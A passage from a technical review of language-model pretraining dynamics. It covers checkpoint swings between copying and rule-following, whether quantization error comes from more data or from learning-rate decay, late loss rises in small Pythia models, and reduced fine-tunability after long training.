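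Some evidence also suggests that the training data influences these swings. Wen, Wu and colleagues selected text that had come just before rises or falls in the original run, then continued training a 32B checkpoint on one set or the other. Each set kept the model on the expected side, while randomly chosen text again produced swings. Purely random drift would not produce this pattern. But they describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and it covers one test and one starting checkpoint.

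It is less clear why one stretch of ordinary pretraining should differ from the next. OLMo 3's data is randomly shuffled, so two samples of 20 billion tokens have almost the same content. Such small differences would matter only if the model were already close to switching between copying and the rule, or if a few documents had a large influence. A few documents could have that influence in principle. In *From Copying to Composition*, mixing about 1.5 million tokens of specially written exercises into 50 million tokens of training moved SmolLM2-1.7B from copying to applying the rule. However, ordinary web text is unlikely to contain such well-targeted examples.

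The evidence for limited capacity is the weakest part of the account. Larger models followed the real task more often after the same number of tokens, but not after the same amount of computation. Wen, Wu and colleagues also did not measure any circuits. In the blog version of May 2026, they attributed the two behaviours to distinct circuits and wrote that the data "decides" which wins. In the abstract of the September paper, they no longer mention distinct circuits and write only that the data "may decide".

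The swings also don't seem to come from a single change inside the model, since a checkpoint can follow the real task on one dataset and the surface pattern on another. On the reversed-label test, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on reviews and on topic labels were almost unrelated. Scores on paraphrases of the same reviews did move together. Effective rank, the measure behind the three geometric stages, did not reliably identify the good checkpoints, because its correlation with performance was strongly positive in some layers and negative in others.

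### Whether Pythia could show the same swings

Pythia's checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, close enough to show a change that takes 20 billion tokens, but nobody appears to have run these tests on them. The harder prompts would probably show little, because a model that always follows the surface pattern has no reversal to show. In the made-up-word task, no sampled checkpoint from the Pythia runs with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters preferred the correct form on average.

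The easier version of the task, which uses codes, would be a better place to look for these swings. The finished Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B are fairly close to even between the copied and correct answers on it, so a modest change in the weights could switch which answer they favor. A steady result on this task would be some evidence that the swings require larger models or longer training, but it would not be conclusive because Pythia's learning rate is also low for the last part of its run.

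No other group seems to have repeated the OLMo 3 tests or published a reply. The nearest independent evidence is *From Copying to Composition*, where the balance between example and request changed direction three times in OLMo 2 13B and repeatedly in the older OLMo 7B. OLMo 3 7B made the shift only once, between 411 and 600 billion tokens. But those two checkpoints are almost 190 billion tokens apart, so the study could have missed a reversal as short as the one in the 32B model. The gap also makes the study's dates for the shift from copying to rules less certain, because any single checkpoint may have been saved during a temporary swing.

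## Quantization error: more data or a lower learning rate?

In 2024, two groups, one of which used Pythia, concluded that language models trained on more text lose more performance when developers round their weights to save memory. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues later varied the amount of data and the learning rate schedule separately, and concluded that the schedule was the main cause of the larger loss.

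### Rounding a model's weights

Developers usually train language models with 16 bits or more per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits cuts the memory to about a quarter of the 16-bit size. It can also make the model faster, because moving weights to the processor takes up much of the time needed to generate text. Converting a finished model in this way is post-training quantization. The simplest method for *b* bits is

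$$q=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right),\qquad \hat w=s\,q,\qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Here *w* is the original weight, *q* is the small whole number that replaces it in storage, and *ŵ* is the weight the model uses after quantization. Each group of weights shares one step size *s*. The table shows four made-up weights. The largest is 0.70, which gives a step size of 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.233 at 3 bits.

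| Original weight | After 4-bit rounding | After 3-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the studies below use a better method called GPTQ, which rounds some weights first and then adjusts the others to make up for the error.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measure the damage as the relative increase in loss:

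$$E=\frac{L(\hat W)}{L(W)}-1$$

If rounding raises a model's loss from 2.50 to 2.60, the relative quantization error is 4%. The 2024 papers use the plain difference, 0.10. The choice matters little here, because if the original loss fell to 2.40 and the difference stayed at 0.10, the relative error would rise only from 4.0% to 4.2%.

### The 2024 result

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and then rounded them. The increase in loss followed

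$$\delta\approx C\,\frac{D^{0.51}}{N^{0.34}}\,e^{-P/\gamma}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of parameters and *P* the number of bits, and *C* and *γ* are fitted constants. Doubling the tokens raises the damage by about 42%. With enough tokens per parameter and few enough bits, further training made the rounded model worse, even though the original model was still improving.

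Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded checkpoints from six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Their fitted formula has almost the same exponent for data:

$$\Delta L\approx 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

They used such fits to forecast how much rounding would harm models trained for much longer. At 4 bits, they expected rounding to raise the loss by 0.2 for a 7B model trained on 4.5 trillion tokens and for a 70B model trained on 17 trillion. An increase of 0.2 means the typical probability of the right token falls by 18%. For models trained on 100 trillion tokens, they predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits.

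Two groups with different models had found nearly the same relationship between quantization error and the amount of training data. But neither had varied the amount of data while holding the learning rate constant.

### Where the models were in their schedules

Ouyang and colleagues took 20 checkpoints from each Pythia model, between steps 512 and 98,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They stopped there because the models begin to see repeated text at about that point. The first two checkpoints fall within the learning-rate warmup. The table shows the learning rate at some of the later checkpoints, calculated from the cosine formula.

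| Step | Training tokens | Learning rate, % of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 29 billion | 98 |
| 36,000 | 75 billion | 87 |
| 57,000 | 120 billion | 69 |
| 71,000 | 149 billion | 55 |
| 86,000 | 180 billion | 41 |
| 98,000 | 206 billion | 30 |

None of these models had finished its schedule, so data and learning rate changed together. In the 12B model, 3-bit rounding did almost no harm until about 100 billion tokens, when the learning rate had fallen to 77% of its peak, and clear damage only after that. Either more data or a lower learning rate could explain this timing. In the 160M and 1B models the damage appeared much earlier, so a falling learning rate is less convincing as an explanation for all of the damage in those models.

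Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. They suggest that a model whose weights have recently been changing a lot can tolerate a small extra change from rounding. This explanation also fits both causes, more data and a lower learning rate. The learning rate directly controls how far the weights move at each step, so they would settle down late in a cosine schedule even if extra data had no effect.

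Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem of unfinished schedules by training a separate model for each amount of data, each with its own complete cosine schedule. They repeated the test on their 30M model with a linear decay, and the damage still grew with data. However, both schedules stretch with the length of the run, so a run of 26 billion tokens spends about 17 times as many steps at low learning rates as a run of 1.5 billion. The test with linear decay therefore could not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more time at a low learning rate.

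### More data at a constant learning rate

SmolLM3 was trained for a long period at a constant learning rate, so we can look at the effect of data alone. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the model's 4-bit error rose quickly early in training and then stayed nearly flat for the rest of that period. Under Ouyang's formula, the error should have more than tripled between 1 and 10 trillion tokens.

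When the learning rate began to fall, the quantization error rose by much more than at any earlier point, though this last part of the run added only about a tenth more data. The unrounded model's loss was still falling, so the model was improving while becoming more sensitive to rounding. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks showed a similar pattern after 3-bit rounding, though with more fluctuation.

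OLMo 2 also fits this account. In all four sizes, the 3-bit error grew slowly during the cosine schedule of pretraining and steeply during mid-training, when the learning rate fell quickly to zero. On its own this is weaker evidence, because Ai2 also changed the data for mid-training. OpenSci's 1.3B model showed the same rise as its learning rate fell, in training runs of different lengths.

The SmolLM3 result does not rule out that training on more data could make a model more fragile in a way that only appears once the learning rate falls. SmolLM3 was annealed once, after 10 trillion tokens, so its main run cannot show whether annealing after 2 trillion would have increased quantization error less.

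### Annealing after different amounts of data

To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with Pythia-160M's architecture at a constant learning rate. They started cooldown branches after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, and annealed the main run at 100 billion. The 4-bit error rose during every cooldown and finished at a comparable level, whereas Ouyang's formula predicts about three times as much damage after 100 billion tokens as after 12 billion. Two other rounding methods gave the same pattern.

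The team then repeated Kumar's comparison with 70M and 160M models. With a cosine schedule for each run, the error again grew clearly with the amount of data, reproducing the older result. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the error grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model.

| Comparison | Data | Learning rate | Quantization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints | Increases | Falls after warmup | Increases |
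| SmolLM3, up to 10 trillion tokens | Increases | Constant | Early rise, then nearly flat |
| SmolLM3, final part | Increases by about a tenth | Falls | Rises sharply |
| 160M model, annealed at six points | Increases eightfold | Ends at zero each time | Similar each time |
| 160M model, complete cosine runs | Increases | Falls over the whole of each run | Increases |

The first row cannot separate the effect of more data from that of the learning rate. The next two rows separate them within a single run, and the fourth resolves the remaining doubt about SmolLM3, at least for a small model. The last row shows that the learning rate when the error is measured cannot fully explain the damage from quantization, because all the complete cosine runs end at a low rate. The time spent at low rates could explain it, since longer cosine runs spend more time there.

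Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide some support for this explanation. They trained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and varied how much of the run they used for annealing. Annealing over the last 20% gave the lowest loss before rounding, but annealing over the last 10% gave a better model after 4-bit rounding.

The length of the cooldown in the 160M experiment is unclear. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues give it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, which would be 19,000 steps for the longest run. If the length was the same for every run, the similar errors could partly reflect equal time at low learning rates. If it was proportional to the length of the run, time at low rates mattered less in this experiment than the cosine results suggest.

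The peak learning rate also affects the error. Among 160M models with similar loss before rounding, quantization degraded those trained with a peak of 0.003 less than those trained with a peak of 0.001. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same pattern across four peaks in OLMo 2 7B after 300 billion tokens. In Ai2's own comparison, annealing left the choice of peak with almost no effect on the unrounded model's loss and test scores, so models that perform about equally before rounding can differ after it.

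### Why a lower learning rate could make a model fragile

Rounding moves every weight a little. How much this raises the loss depends on how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights. For a small change Δ,

$$L(W+\Delta)-L(W)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions. The largest is the usual measure of sharpness, and the sum of all of them is the trace. If rounding errors were independent and random, with an average of zero and variance *σ*², the expected increase in loss would be

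$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

In a model with only two directions, with curvatures of 8 and 2, a rounding error of 0.1 in each direction raises the loss by ½ × 0.01 × (8 + 2) = 0.05. If both curvatures double, the same rounding error raises the loss by 0.10. Real rounding is less simple because GPTQ makes adjustments to limit the damage, but the example shows why the trace, which is the sum of the curvatures, may matter more than sharpness alone.

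The learning rate can limit curvature. Suppose the weights are a distance *x* from the bottom of a valley with curvature *λ*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* moves them to

$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

If the curvature *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights leave the valley, so training can settle only where *λ* is below 2/*η*. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, because these models train on random batches with optimizers that rescale each weight's step.

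Measurements fit the idea fairly well. In the 160M model, sharpness rose rapidly whenever Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues lowered the learning rate. It also rose early in training while the learning rate was constant, but then the largest eigenvalue increased while the others stayed low. During the decay, all 25 eigenvalues they tracked increased. The trace was stable at a constant learning rate and jumped during the decay, much as the quantization error did. Rofin and colleagues also conclude that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model sharper.

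*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) also reports that, in a GPT-style model trained at a constant learning rate, measures of sharpness rose at first and then fluctuated below the stability limit. So we might expect sharpness to rise early and then plateau during training at a constant rate, which resembles the early rise and long plateau in SmolLM3's quantization error.

The distance that rounding moves the weights explains quantization error less well than the curvature of the loss does. In the 160M models, rounding moved the weights further when the peak learning rate had been high, yet the loss increased less. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tested whether the growth of the loss gradient near the end of training was responsible for the error. They reduced this growth with a modified optimizer, but the quantization error was almost identical.

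### Changing the curvature directly

The schedule experiments are good evidence that lowering the learning rate increases the quantization error. They do not show that curvature is the reason, because the learning rate, the curvature and the error all changed together in these runs. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues present the curvature explanation as a hypothesis.

Watts and colleagues came closer to a direct test with an optimizer called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flatter regions of the loss. Starting from OLMo 2 1B at the end of pretraining, the team repeated Ai2's mid-training once with its usual optimizer and once with SAM. Both runs used 50 billion tokens of the same data and the same falling learning rate.

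Before rounding, the two models had average benchmark scores of 43.2 and 42.9. After 4-bit rounding, the SAM model lost 40% less than the other. Both models used the same learning-rate schedule, so the learning rate cannot account for the difference. This makes curvature a more likely cause, though SAM changes the whole path of training and could have other effects. The team's curvature measurements also come from 60M models and were taken along the direction in which fine-tuning, rather than rounding, moves the weights.

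### What the schedule leaves unexplained

Data may still matter in very small models. Besides the slow error growth at 70M, the 160M model's error increased slightly even while its learning rate was constant. Watts and colleagues found stronger growth in 60M models trained on 12 to 192 billion tokens, both with a cosine schedule and with a warmup-stable-decay schedule that annealed over the last 10%. Their longest runs reached 3,200 tokens per parameter, about five times as many as Catalan-Tatjer's 160M model. Because they annealed for a fixed percentage of training, longer runs also had longer annealing, so these results don't fully separate the effects of more data and a lower learning rate either.

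A high number of tokens per parameter does not always make a model fragile before annealing. SmolLM3 had trained on about 3,300 tokens per parameter when its learning rate began to fall, and its quantization error was still nearly flat. Model size might explain the difference from the 60M models, but nobody has annealed a model of SmolLM3's size at several widely spaced points and compared the results after rounding.

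The type of schedule does not determine quantization error by itself. In one of Catalan-Tatjer's comparisons, a cosine run with a much higher peak learning rate had lower quantization error and lower loss than warmup-stable-decay runs. Stronger weight decay also reduced the error among models with similar loss, though by less than a higher learning rate did. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents after pretraining lowered the error, and later training on reasoning raised it again.

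Two of the large open models, Amber and Apertus, also behaved irregularly. Amber's error rose abruptly after a brief spike in the loss, for no known reason. Apertus's error was large and unstable from the start, possibly because of numerical problems. Both models still became more fragile as the learning rate fell, but Apertus is poor evidence that the error stays flat at a constant learning rate, even though its schedule would otherwise suit the test.

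Neither of the 2024 groups appears to have published a direct reply, although Aditi Raghunathan is an author of both Kumar's paper and Watts's. Later work has continued to find a disadvantage to annealing. In *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that for 1.3B models, averaging checkpoints from a constant-rate run gave better results after rounding than either of two decay schedules. The advantage was largest at 2 bits.

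Newer scaling laws mostly cover models trained with quantization, not models quantized after training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that, in models trained on OLMo 2's pretraining data, 4-bit error grows with the number of training tokens and shrinks with model size. These models train with the rounding in place, so their weights can adapt to it. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) likewise predicts the loss of models trained at low precision. A data effect in such models does not show that one exists when developers round the weights after training.

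No one has yet run a fairly simple experiment on Pythia, which is to anneal several checkpoints on the original data, with cooldowns of the same length, and then quantize them. If quantization still degrades the later checkpoints more, data has an effect in Pythia separate from that of the learning rate. Until someone does this, Ouyang's formula describes how much quantization degrades Pythia's checkpoints under one learning-rate schedule, and its forecasts for models trained on trillions of tokens have little support.

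## What very long training does to small models

Besides making a model more fragile to rounding, long training may harm small models in two other ways. In small Pythia models, the loss rises late in training, but this has not appeared in comparable newer models. In the first OLMo 1B, the base model keeps improving, but versions fine-tuned from the latest checkpoint do worse than versions fine-tuned from an earlier one. This problem has also appeared in comparable newer models, though the falling learning rate seems to explain much of it.

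### Small Pythia models that get worse

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss reached a minimum and then rose, which they call saturation. To see how far the small models fell short, they fitted a scaling law to the larger ones:

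$$L(N,T)=\frac{119.09}{N^{0.246}}+\frac{410.7}{T^{0.28}}+1.69$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of training tokens. They fitted only the first term and took the other constants from Hoffmann's 2022 paper. On average, the final checkpoints of the small models did 8% worse than the formula predicts, and the checkpoints with the lowest loss did about 4% worse.

Accuracy fell too. These are the scores for Pythia-160M:

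| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| SciQ | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 46.5 | 43.2 |

The timing is odd, because Pythia's learning rate falls late in training, and a falling learning rate normally lowers the loss.

### The narrow output layer

Godey and colleagues blame the unembedding matrix *W*, which turns the hidden state *h* into token scores:

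$$z = Wh$$

If the hidden state has *d* dimensions, every possible list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* patterns. Pythia-160M has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 dimensions, so it builds all its predictions from 768 patterns. If predicting real text takes more than 768 patterns, no hidden state can give exactly the right probabilities. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

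To find out how many dimensions matter in practice, the team froze several pretrained models, replaced the unembedding with a rank-limited one, and trained the replacement on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The team also used 5-gram counts to estimate how many dimensions are needed. Using 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error in reproducing the 5-gram probabilities, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. By that stricter standard, even OLMo 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions, is too narrow.

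The unembedding also changed at about the time the loss rose. Its singular values, which measure how strongly it uses each direction, had been growing more even, but then one suddenly became much larger than the rest. Around the same time, the last layer's hidden states for different texts became much more alike.

A narrow layer can explain why a small model stops improving, but it explains a decline less well, because the layer is just as narrow at the best checkpoint as at the last one. Something must also push the weights away from a better solution the model had already reached. Pythia-410M doesn't fully fit this explanation either. Its loss also rises, but its hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, and those in the last layer do not become alike in the same way.

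### Low rank without a decline

Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether low rank causes the decline. They trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M except that its attention and feedforward layers run one after the other instead of in parallel. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose late in training just as the effective rank of the unembedding dropped sharply, but neither happened in the OLMo-style model.

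They then trained another OLMo-style model of the same size on 8 billion tokens with a small batch size. Its rank gradually fell much lower, yet its loss did not rise. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline, though this run was short compared with Pythia's 300 billion tokens. The paper also concludes that low rank is not necessary for the decline, but this claim has less support because none of the three models compared had both a rising loss and a high rank.

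Kulkarni and colleagues suspect Pythia's parallel layers and also note that Pythia-14M has an unusually large top singular value, but they did not test either idea separately. The parallel layout is the obvious first candidate because it is the only architectural difference, though differences in training software could also matter.

Low rank can be harmful. Some of the team's models with 4 million parameters and low weight decay performed well despite a very low rank, but rounding their weights reduced their performance much more than it did for other models.

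### A bottleneck for learning

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, revise the argument about the output layer. They prove that a hidden state with only two dimensions is enough, in principle, to give the most likely next token its correct probability. They argue that the bigger problem is training. The errors in the scores reach the rest of the network through the same matrix:

$$\nabla_h L = W^{\top}\,\nabla_z L$$

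This step turns one number per vocabulary token into only *d* numbers, so it loses much of the information about the errors. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the lost part has 95% to 99% of the length of the original error vector. The remaining part is at right angles to the lost part, so it has about 14% to 31% of the original length. Much of this loss follows from the dimensions alone. A random projection from 100,000 dimensions to 2,048, roughly the sizes in OLMo 2 1B, would keep about 14% of the length.

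An experiment on how the output layer's rank affects training used eight models with 2 billion parameters and the same inner layers, but limited the rank to between 32 and 4,096. The model with rank 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with rank 32 reached after 11 billion. Doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 still raised the average test score by 0.55 points.

They also invented a language in which every text repeats a single token. A model with 576 dimensions learned it easily when the vocabulary had 1,024 tokens. When the vocabulary had 131,072, the model failed at every learning rate they tried, even though each token appeared about 300 times in training.

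These results are good evidence that a narrow output layer slows learning, but they don't explain why a model would get worse. In OLMo 2 1B, the share of the error signal that disappears stays almost constant from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden decline on its own.

### Newer small models keep improving

Some of the best evidence on whether other small models decline comes from *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained OLMo-style models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters outside the embeddings. These models have 192 to 576 dimensions, well below the threshold of 1,000. The 30M model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) kept falling as training runs got longer, up to the longest run of 128 billion tokens. That is about 4,300 tokens for each parameter outside the embeddings, compared with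 about 3,500 for Pythia-160M.

Larger models also kept improving over much longer runs. In the same paper, the first OLMo 1B improved on every test up to 3 trillion tokens. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 1B models on 350 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The best average score on seven tests rose from 59.7 to 62.2 with the longer training. However, the lowest validation loss was also higher in the longer runs (2.58 versus 2.36), which is hard to reconcile with the better scores unless the validation text differed.

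In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) also report saturation, but they use the word to mean that scores level off. They trained models with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters on 10 to 320 billion tokens. The 1B model's average score rose from about 46% at 20 billion tokens to 52% at 80 billion, then gained less than a point more by 160 billion. Across their models, gains became small at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter.

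The late decline therefore seems to come from Pythia's recipe rather than from long training in general. None of these studies covers a model with fewer than 1,000 dimensions trained on trillions of tokens, the case where a narrow output layer should matter most.

### OLMo 1B after instruction tuning

A base model can improve while becoming a worse starting point for fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned six checkpoints of the first OLMo 1B, trained on 40 billion to 3.1 trillion tokens, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations. For each, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best answers to instructions.

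The model fine-tuned from the 3.1-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC than the one fine-tuned from the 2.35-trillion-token checkpoint. It performed at the same level as the model fine-tuned from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the last half of pretraining brought no net benefit after fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, the checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images. Scores on images kept rising with more pretraining, but later checkpoints lost more of their ability on text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the loss was large enough to make later checkpoints worse overall than earlier ones.

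The evidence that OLMo 1B declines after 2.35 trillion tokens comes from a single later checkpoint. Each result is an average of three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the noise from fine-tuning but not the variation between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints. The last checkpoint also has the lowest learning rate of the six, so this experiment cannot show whether the extra tokens or the lower rate caused the decline. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning rate differs between checkpoints.

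They found no such decline in OLMo 2 7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but this doesn't rule out a decline in larger models. At that point, OLMo 2 7B had seen only about 420 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,600 for OLMo 1B at the end of its run, and its learning rate was still about 40% of its peak. All the OLMo 2 checkpoints they used came from before mid-training, during which the learning rate falls to zero.

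### Progressive sensitivity and the U-shaped curve

To remove the difference in final learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained their 15M, 30M and 90M models separately on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with a cosine schedule that fell to zero each time. They first added random noise to the finished weights:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *γ* sets the strength of the noise, and *Σ* scales the noise to the size of each layer's weights before training. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens. The paper calls this progressive sensitivity.

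Perplexity after the noise is the sum of the base model's perplexity and the damage. The first falls quickly at the start of training and then more slowly, while the second keeps growing. A made-up example shows how this produces a U-shaped curve:

| Training tokens | Base perplexity | Added by noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30.0 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| 16 billion | 27.0 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
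| 32 billion | 25.0 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 64 billion | 24.0 | 4.5 | 28.5 |
| 128 billion | 23.5 | 8.0 | 31.5 |

In this example, training beyond 32 billion tokens improves the base model but makes the noisy one worse. Stronger noise causes more damage, so further training starts to hurt the noisy model earlier.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern, and higher rates made the turning point come earlier. Developers can instead choose a rate for each model, and a more sensitive model may do better with a lower one. This helped only in some cases. Even with the rate tuned for the new task, longer pretraining eventually raised perplexity on general text for four of six datasets. On two of the six, it eventually hurt performance on the new task itself.

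A simplified model offers one explanation for the curve. Springer and colleagues analysed a network of two *d* × *d* matrices that learns to reproduce a third matrix. It learns the strongest feature of that matrix first, then the next strongest, and so on. If the *n*th feature has strength *σ<sub>n</sub>*, learning it changes the loss after noise by

$$\tilde L_n-\tilde L_{n-1}\ge(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

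Each new feature makes the network more accurate, but it also adds a direction along which noise can cause error. If the feature's strength *σ<sub>n</sub>* is less than 2*dγ*², the added error outweighs the gain in accuracy. For example, with *d* = 100 and *γ* = 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the noisy network worse.

This derivation has no learning rate schedule, so it gives a reason to expect some harm from longer training even without decay. But it assumes infinitely small training steps, so the result may not apply to a language model training at a high learning rate, where the steps are large and noisy.

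The experiments with 15M to 90M models also have the same problem as Kumar's cosine runs. The longest run spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as the shortest, so the extra damage could come from the longer time at low learning rates rather than from the extra tokens.

### Fine-tuning before and after decay

SmolLM3 offers a clearer comparison because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints with the same learning rate and number of steps each time. They measured the angle between the main directions of the hidden states before and after fine-tuning. That angle stayed about the same for checkpoints from the constant-rate period and jumped once the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The loss of general ability from fine-tuning also jumped at that point.

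If token count alone caused the damage, the damage should have grown during those 10 trillion tokens. The result does not rule out that longer training makes the later decay more harmful. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

Fine-tuning every checkpoint at the same learning rate could also exaggerate the difference between them. In four 1B models, including the first OLMo and OLMo 2, lower fine-tuning learning rates preserved more general ability even when the models reached the same training loss on the new data. As the size of a single step increased, the change in hidden states grew in proportion but the improvement in loss grew more slowly, so larger steps changed the model more for each unit of improvement. Checkpoints from after the learning-rate decay responded as if the fine-tuning rate were higher, so fine-tuning them at a lower rate might avoid part of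 the damage.

### Pretraining without decay

Yano and colleagues tested the effect of learning-rate decay by training models with and without it. For each model size, they trained one model at a constant learning rate after warmup and six others with linear, cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at zero or a tenth of the peak. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, choosing the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each one.

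The table compares the model without decay to the best of the six others. Base scores are averaged over seven tests, and fine-tuned scores over three others.

| Model and pretraining tokens | Base, best with decay | Base, no decay | Fine-tuned, best with decay | Fine-tuned, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion | 59.7 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 54.4 |
| 8B, 0.5 or 1 trillion | 67.1 | 66.3 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
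| 1B, 2 trillion | 62.2 | 60.7 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

The paper lists 500 billion tokens for the 8B model, but its number of steps and batch size give 1 trillion.

Without decay, the base models were worse but the fine-tuned models were better. The gains are small, and one in the first row could easily be chance. But the model without decay also did better in three experiments that included mid-training, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, so it did better in all six comparisons. It was compared with the best of several alternatives, which favours decay, so its advantage over a typical schedule is larger.

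The advantage did not hold on every test. After fine-tuning, the 8B model without decay scored 42.7 on MMLU, while the best model with decay scored 43.7. The 1B model trained on 350 billion tokens also scored slightly lower on MMLU.

The models without decay still went through annealing, because the learning rate fell to zero during fine-tuning. They may have benefited from this annealing while they learned the new task. The best fine-tuning rate for the models in the first two rows was 0.0003, the same as their peak rate in pretraining. Most of the models with decay did best at a third of that rate, which fits the finding that they tolerate only smaller steps.

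The mid-training experiments used Ai2's OLMo 2 data. The combination closest to OLMo 2's own recipe was a cosine schedule ending at a tenth of the peak learning rate, followed by a linear decay to zero. After fine-tuning, models trained this way scored lower than models trained with no decay, by 4.5 points at 1B and 5.2 points at 8B. They were already behind before fine-tuning, by 3.0 points at 1B and 8.0 points at 8B, so fragility is probably not the main reason. Their learning rate was so low when they started on the new data that they probably learned less from it.

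### How much is due to tokens and how much to decay

Decay has a clear effect when the number of tokens stays the same. The evidence comes from the results without decay and from 60M models that Watts and colleagues annealed for different lengths of time. Annealing over the last 5% of the run, the shortest period they tried, gave the best combination of learning new code and keeping general ability, but not the best base model. Higher peak learning rates also helped, even when they made the base model worse.

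The effect of token count is harder to isolate. Qi and colleagues trained each model through a complete learning-rate schedule, then trained it further on maths, fine-tuned it and, in some cases, applied reinforcement learning. With answers chosen by majority vote over 16 attempts, the 1B model scored 8% on maths after 20 billion pretraining tokens, 15% after 80 billion and 17% after 320 billion. On code, logic, table and commonsense questions, however, its majority-vote scores fell slightly between 160 and 320 billion tokens, from 25.6% to 24.8% after fine-tuning and from 31.6% to 29.9% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on single answers did not fall, so this is only weak evidence that longer pretraining did harm. The longer runs may also have spent more steps at low learning rates, so token count may not be the only cause of these differences.

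Yano and colleagues report one result that learning-rate decay during pretraining cannot explain. They trained a 1B model without decay on 350 billion tokens and on 2 trillion. The longer run produced a better base model, scoring 60.7 rather than 58.0, but after fine-tuning it scored lower on MMLU (34.5 versus 35.9) and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (38.7 versus 43.4). This resembles catastrophic overtraining. However, the longer run also used batches four times as large, and the unexplained difference in validation loss suggests that other things may have changed too.

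Learning-rate decay probably accounts for most of the extra fragility in models with a billion or more parameters. The strongest evidence is SmolLM3, which saw several times as many tokens as OLMo 1B but showed no matching increase in damage until its learning rate fell. In models below 100 million parameters, more tokens may well add to the problem, but every experiment that shows this also trains for longer at low learning rates. Fine-tuning models after equally long cooldowns, started from several points in one constant-rate run, would separate the effect of more tokens from that of decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used a similar design to study rounding, but none of these studies used it for fine-tuning.

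### Training for a flatter loss

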